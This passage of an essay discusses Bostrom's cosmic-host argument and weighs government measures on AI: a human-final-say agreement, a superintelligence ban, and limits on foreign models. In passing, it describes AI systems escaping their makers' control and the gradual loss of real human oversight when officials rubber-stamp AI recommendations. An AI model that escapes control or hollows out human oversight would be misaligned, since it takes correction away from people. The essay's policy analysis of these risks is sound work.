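The comparison with a guest has a weakness, which Bostrom partly concedes. Unlike a guest, who can hear what the host wants, humanity has received no message and can only guess by thinking about morality for itself. History also gives people reason to be careful with claims to higher authority. Quigaltum was sensible to demand that Soto, a stranger who made such a claim, dry up the river. Europeans often took better machines as a sign of better morals. Bostrom's argument rests on superior knowledge, which is a stronger basis than superior machines, but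 a mind could know far more than we do and still not care about us.

A weaker form of his humility seems right. People have changed their minds about slavery and human sacrifice, and some of those changes came after contact with outsiders. A rule that prevented AI from changing any present human value would also preserve the mistaken ones.

### What governments could do

Governments could try to keep AI under control in several ways, each based on an assumption about where the danger lies. For example, nations could agree that humans must always have the final say over AI.

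Such an agreement would mainly address AI that its makers no longer control. It assumes that rival governments can trust each other to comply and that the people formally in charge will have real influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt the second assumption. An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends, because checking would take weeks, has only formal control. A promise of human control also does not specify which humans should have it.

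A country could go further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. A ban would require lawmakers to describe a dangerous system before anyone has built one. If the description is too broad, it will cover ordinary software, and if it is too narrow, companies will work around it. Other countries would also have to stop, or the country with the ban might face a superintelligence built abroad. The law that protects North Sentinel survives partly because outsiders lose little by obeying it, but AI companies would lose a great deal by obeying a ban. Bostrom raises a different objection, that the cosmic host might dislike any delay that made it likely people would never build superintelligence. He worries less about a short pause by one leading developer than about a worldwide moratorium, which might become permanent as opinion hardened and regulators gained power. The host's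 wishes are a very speculative reason to oppose a law, and the ordinary risks of building superintelligence too early seem much easier to estimate.

Limits on foreign models address a different worry, about who builds the AI. A government could keep a rival country's models out of its offices and other sensitive places, and help domestic companies build alternatives. This mild form of defensive reform assumes that a country controls the AI it builds. That may hold for spying or sabotage, but these limits would not stop a domestic system from escaping its makers' control, or prevent the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most countries do not build leading models, so they could not shut out all foreign AI without giving up the most capable systems.
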